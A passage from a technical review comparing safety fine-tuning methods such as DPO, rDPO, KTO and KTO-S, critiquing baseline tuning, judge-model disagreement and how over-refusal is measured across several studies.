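The bad result came from Zhao and colleagues' LLaMA-3.1 model. On a second test, AdvBench-X, rDPO made the model safer in Chinese, Japanese and Korean but more harmful in English, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. In Bengali, the rate of harmful responses rose from 40% to 61%. The model's scores for following ordinary instructions in Bengali and Swahili went up slightly, so losing its command of these languages doesn't explain the result. Likelihood displacement is a possible cause, since rDPO's push on each pair never fades, but Zhao and colleagues didn't measure it. DPO, trained on the same pairs, was the second safest of their baselines on MultiJail.

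In Yang and colleagues' tests, the same pattern holds on prompts from other sources. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, LLaMA-3-8B failed 41% of the time after DPO, 61% after cDPO and 6% after rDPO. The three methods rank in order of the weight they give a pair at the start of training, as they did in Chowdhury and colleagues' test on Anthropic HH. Because Yang and colleagues used one learning rate for every method, DPO may simply have trained too little, so the results are weaker support for rDPO than they appear.

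A larger starting weight can't fully explain these results. Dr. DPO starts with the same weight as DPO, yet with LLaMA-3-8B it failed only 4.4% of the time on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, less often than rDPO. Dr. DPO discounts labels that contradict the model, which would help if the dataset contains mistakes or pairs that are hard to rank. On Pythia-2.8B, an older and weaker model, rDPO had no advantage over DPO. rDPO failed 57.8% of the time, DPO 57.1% and Dr. DPO 30.0%.

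SFT probably did poorly in this study because it was trained on the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, many of which are unsafe. It did far better in Lim and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4o wrote the refusals. A benchmark that trains SFT on chosen responses without checking that they are safe is testing a careless use of the method.

### How much tuning the baselines received

A proposed method can look better than it is if its inventors tune it more carefully than the baselines. The three studies that include rDPO guarded against this in different ways.

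| Study | Learning rates | Settings specific to each method |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Five values from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ | β, ε and KTO's weights not stated |
| Zhao and colleagues | Five values from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Three values of β for DPO, rDPO and KTO; KTO's weights both 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the preference methods | β of 0.1; ε not stated |

Searching the same range of learning rates for every method can favor some methods over others. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO on models of this size, and Qin and colleagues included that value in their search. Zhao and colleagues searched only up to 1 × 10⁻⁶, so their KTO baseline may have learned too slowly. With 700 pairs and a batch size of 8, one pass through the data is only about 88 updates, too few to make up much for a low rate. Their range did include DPO's default of 5 × 10⁻⁷,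 and DPO beat KTO by four points on MultiJail with LLaMA-3.1.

Zhao and colleagues tuned the settings specific to each method, but their search for rDPO included at most one usable value of ε. The paper lists the values as "[01, 0.5]", presumably meaning 0.1 and 0.5, and the rDPO loss divides by zero at 0.5. A value of 0.1 assumes that 10% of the pairs are reversed, but the dataset was built so that almost none are.

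One setting in Yang and colleagues' method is the share of the model's neurons it treats as critical to safety. They chose 1%, and a chart of failure rates on four of the test benchmarks shows that this worked best of the shares they tried. They don't report a comparable search for the baselines. Still, their method can be combined with other losses, and it improved on Dr. DPO by only a few percentage points with LLaMA-3-8B, so the baseline it started from was already strong.

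Qin and colleagues also tested the effect of replacing GPT-4o with Qwen3-32B, an open model, to write the training responses. For Qwen-3-8B on PKU-SafeRLHF, the rate rose from 19.0% to 21.5% after SFT and from 18.9% to 21.3% after DPO. Changing the model that wrote the responses made a larger difference than changing the fine-tuning method, since the four methods' rates differed by only about one point. The main result tables give one score per method, with no range from repeated training runs, so it is unclear whether a one-point lead would hold with a different random seed.

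### What the judges count as safe

All four studies rely mainly on other models to judge the responses, and the choice of judge can reverse the baselines' ranking. Qin and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 to judge the same PKU-SafeRLHF responses that GPT-4o had judged.

| Training | LLaMA-3, GPT-4o | LLaMA-3, GPT-5.5 | LLaMA-3, GLM-5.2 | Qwen-3, GPT-4o | Qwen-3, GPT-5.5 | Qwen-3, GLM-5.2 |
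|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.2% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 19.0% | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| DPO | 8.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% | 18.9% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| rDPO | 6.4% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 18.7% | 14.2% | 14.6% |
| KTO | 5.1% | 2.4% | 5.1% | 18.0% | 15.7% | 14.9% |

The order of SFT, DPO, rDPO and KTO depends on the judge. With LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4o ranks rDPO third and the other two judges rank it first. With Qwen-3-8B, GPT-4o ranks KTO first and GPT-5.5 ranks it last. Qin and colleagues write in one caption that the judges rank the methods consistently, but that is roughly true only of the large gap between their own method and these four.

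Five annotators also checked a sample of 1,956 responses and agreed with GPT-4o more than 97% of the time. All of these responses came from Qin and colleagues' method, and the annotators read them in English machine translation. The check therefore provides little evidence about whether GPT-4o judged the four baselines evenly.

The results from Yang and colleagues' two judges differ far more. Before any training, LLaMA-3-8B failed on 87.5% of HarmBench prompts according to MD-Judge but only 23.5% according to a judge from Nvidia. After SFT, the failure rate rose by 6 points to 93.5% according to MD-Judge, and by 58 points to 81.5% according to the Nvidia judge. A pretrained model often rambles instead of answering, and the Nvidia judge may have classified this rambling as harmless.

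Differences in procedure also make it risky to compare attack success rates across studies. Qin and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without further training, on MultiJail with GPT-4o as the judge. Over the six languages that both studies cover, Qin and colleagues report an average rate of 27.2% and Zhao and colleagues report 37.6%, a difference larger than most of the gaps between training methods. In Bengali alone, the rates are 34.9% and 73.0%, respectively. Zhao and colleagues translated the responses into English before judging them and counted only a meaningful refusal as safe, while Qin and colleagues also accepted other responses without unsafe content.

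Lim and colleagues' toxicity scores are also flawed because they count some refusals as toxic. After SFT, their model refused 98.5% of unsafe prompts, yet 9.8% of its responses to the same prompts were rated toxic. These figures add up to 108.3%, so at least 8.3% of the responses were counted as both. The model may have quoted the offensive terms it was objecting to, since Lim and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of harmful Singlish words when it wrote the training refusals. KTO without SFT had a lower toxicity rate, but part of that advantage may come from writing fewer refusals that the classifier could mark as toxic.

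The toxicity rate of the study's best model, SFT followed by KTO, fell from 50.5% to 8.7%. That is a reduction of 83%, not the study's headline figure of 99%. The 99% figure matches the fall in the share of unsafe prompts that the model didn't refuse, from 90.7% to 0.4%.

### Refusals that look like safety

None of the benchmarks Yang and colleagues use measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. A model that politely refused every request would have an attack success rate near zero. They argue that their method doesn't make models too cautious, because the win rate rises as the failure rate falls. But their win rate also measures safety, so a model that refused everything could do well on both.

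Lim and colleagues measured over-refusal with 12,500 harmless prompts, and their results show that a harm score alone can be misleading. They also tested their models on TOXIGEN, a set of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. DPO without SFT produced toxic responses 6.1% of the time, compared with 9.8% for SFT and 9.4% for KTO, but it also refused more than two thirds of the harmless Singlish prompts. The model trained with SFT and then KTO on pairs alone had the lowest TOXIGEN rate of all, 4.5%, and it also over-refused heavily. When KTO's data included the harmless prompts, the rate was 5.9%.

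The loss of general ability was small in this study. On a standard set of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following tests, the average score fell by 2.9% after SFT and rose by 2.1% after KTO alone. It also fell by 2.9% after SFT followed by KTO, so nearly all of the loss came from the SFT stage.

### KTO-S

Lim and colleagues also proposed a variant of KTO to deal with the sudden jump in KL divergence they saw when training without SFT. They suspected that the reference point z0 was flattening the loss in the wrong places.

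Lim and colleagues give an example with two desirable responses, both with an implicit reward r of 10. The first has a z0 of 5 and the second has a z0 of 10. With β at 1, KTO's u is 5 for the first and 0 for the second, so their gradient weights are 0.007 and 0.25. The second response gets far more weight, although its larger z0 means the model has drifted further from the reference model. Lim and colleagues wanted greater drift to reduce the weight.

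Their variant, KTO-S, changes the sign of z0 when the implicit reward is positive:

u = β(r + z0) if r > 0

u = β(r − z0) if r < 0

In the example, u becomes 15 and 20, and both responses have almost no influence. Responses with negative rewards get the same weight as before.

The change in KTO-S removes much of the purpose of the reference point. Any positive reward now counts as a gain, even one below z0, and a larger z0 makes the gain look bigger. The prompt-dependent term Z(x), which cancels in KTO when z0 is exact, no longer cancels for responses with positive reward. An unsafe response that has become more probable also gets a weaker correction. Its weight falls from 0.045 under KTO to 0.0009 under KTO-S when r = 2, z0 = 5 and β = 1.

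| Training | Toxic responses to unsafe prompts | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| KTO-S | 5.1% | 75.2% | 3.9% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO-S | 8.5% | 99.5% | 4.1% |

Lim and colleagues report that KTO-S made training steadier, with the loss falling faster and KL divergence fluctuating less, but hardly changed the safety scores. After SFT, KTO-S refused four times as many harmless prompts as KTO did, or nearly 400 more of the 12,500. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect z0 to be close to zero when the model has already had SFT on the same desirable responses, and the KTO and KTO-S losses are identical when z0 is zero. The extra refusals could therefore be ordinary variation between training runs, which repeating both runs with several random seeds would test.
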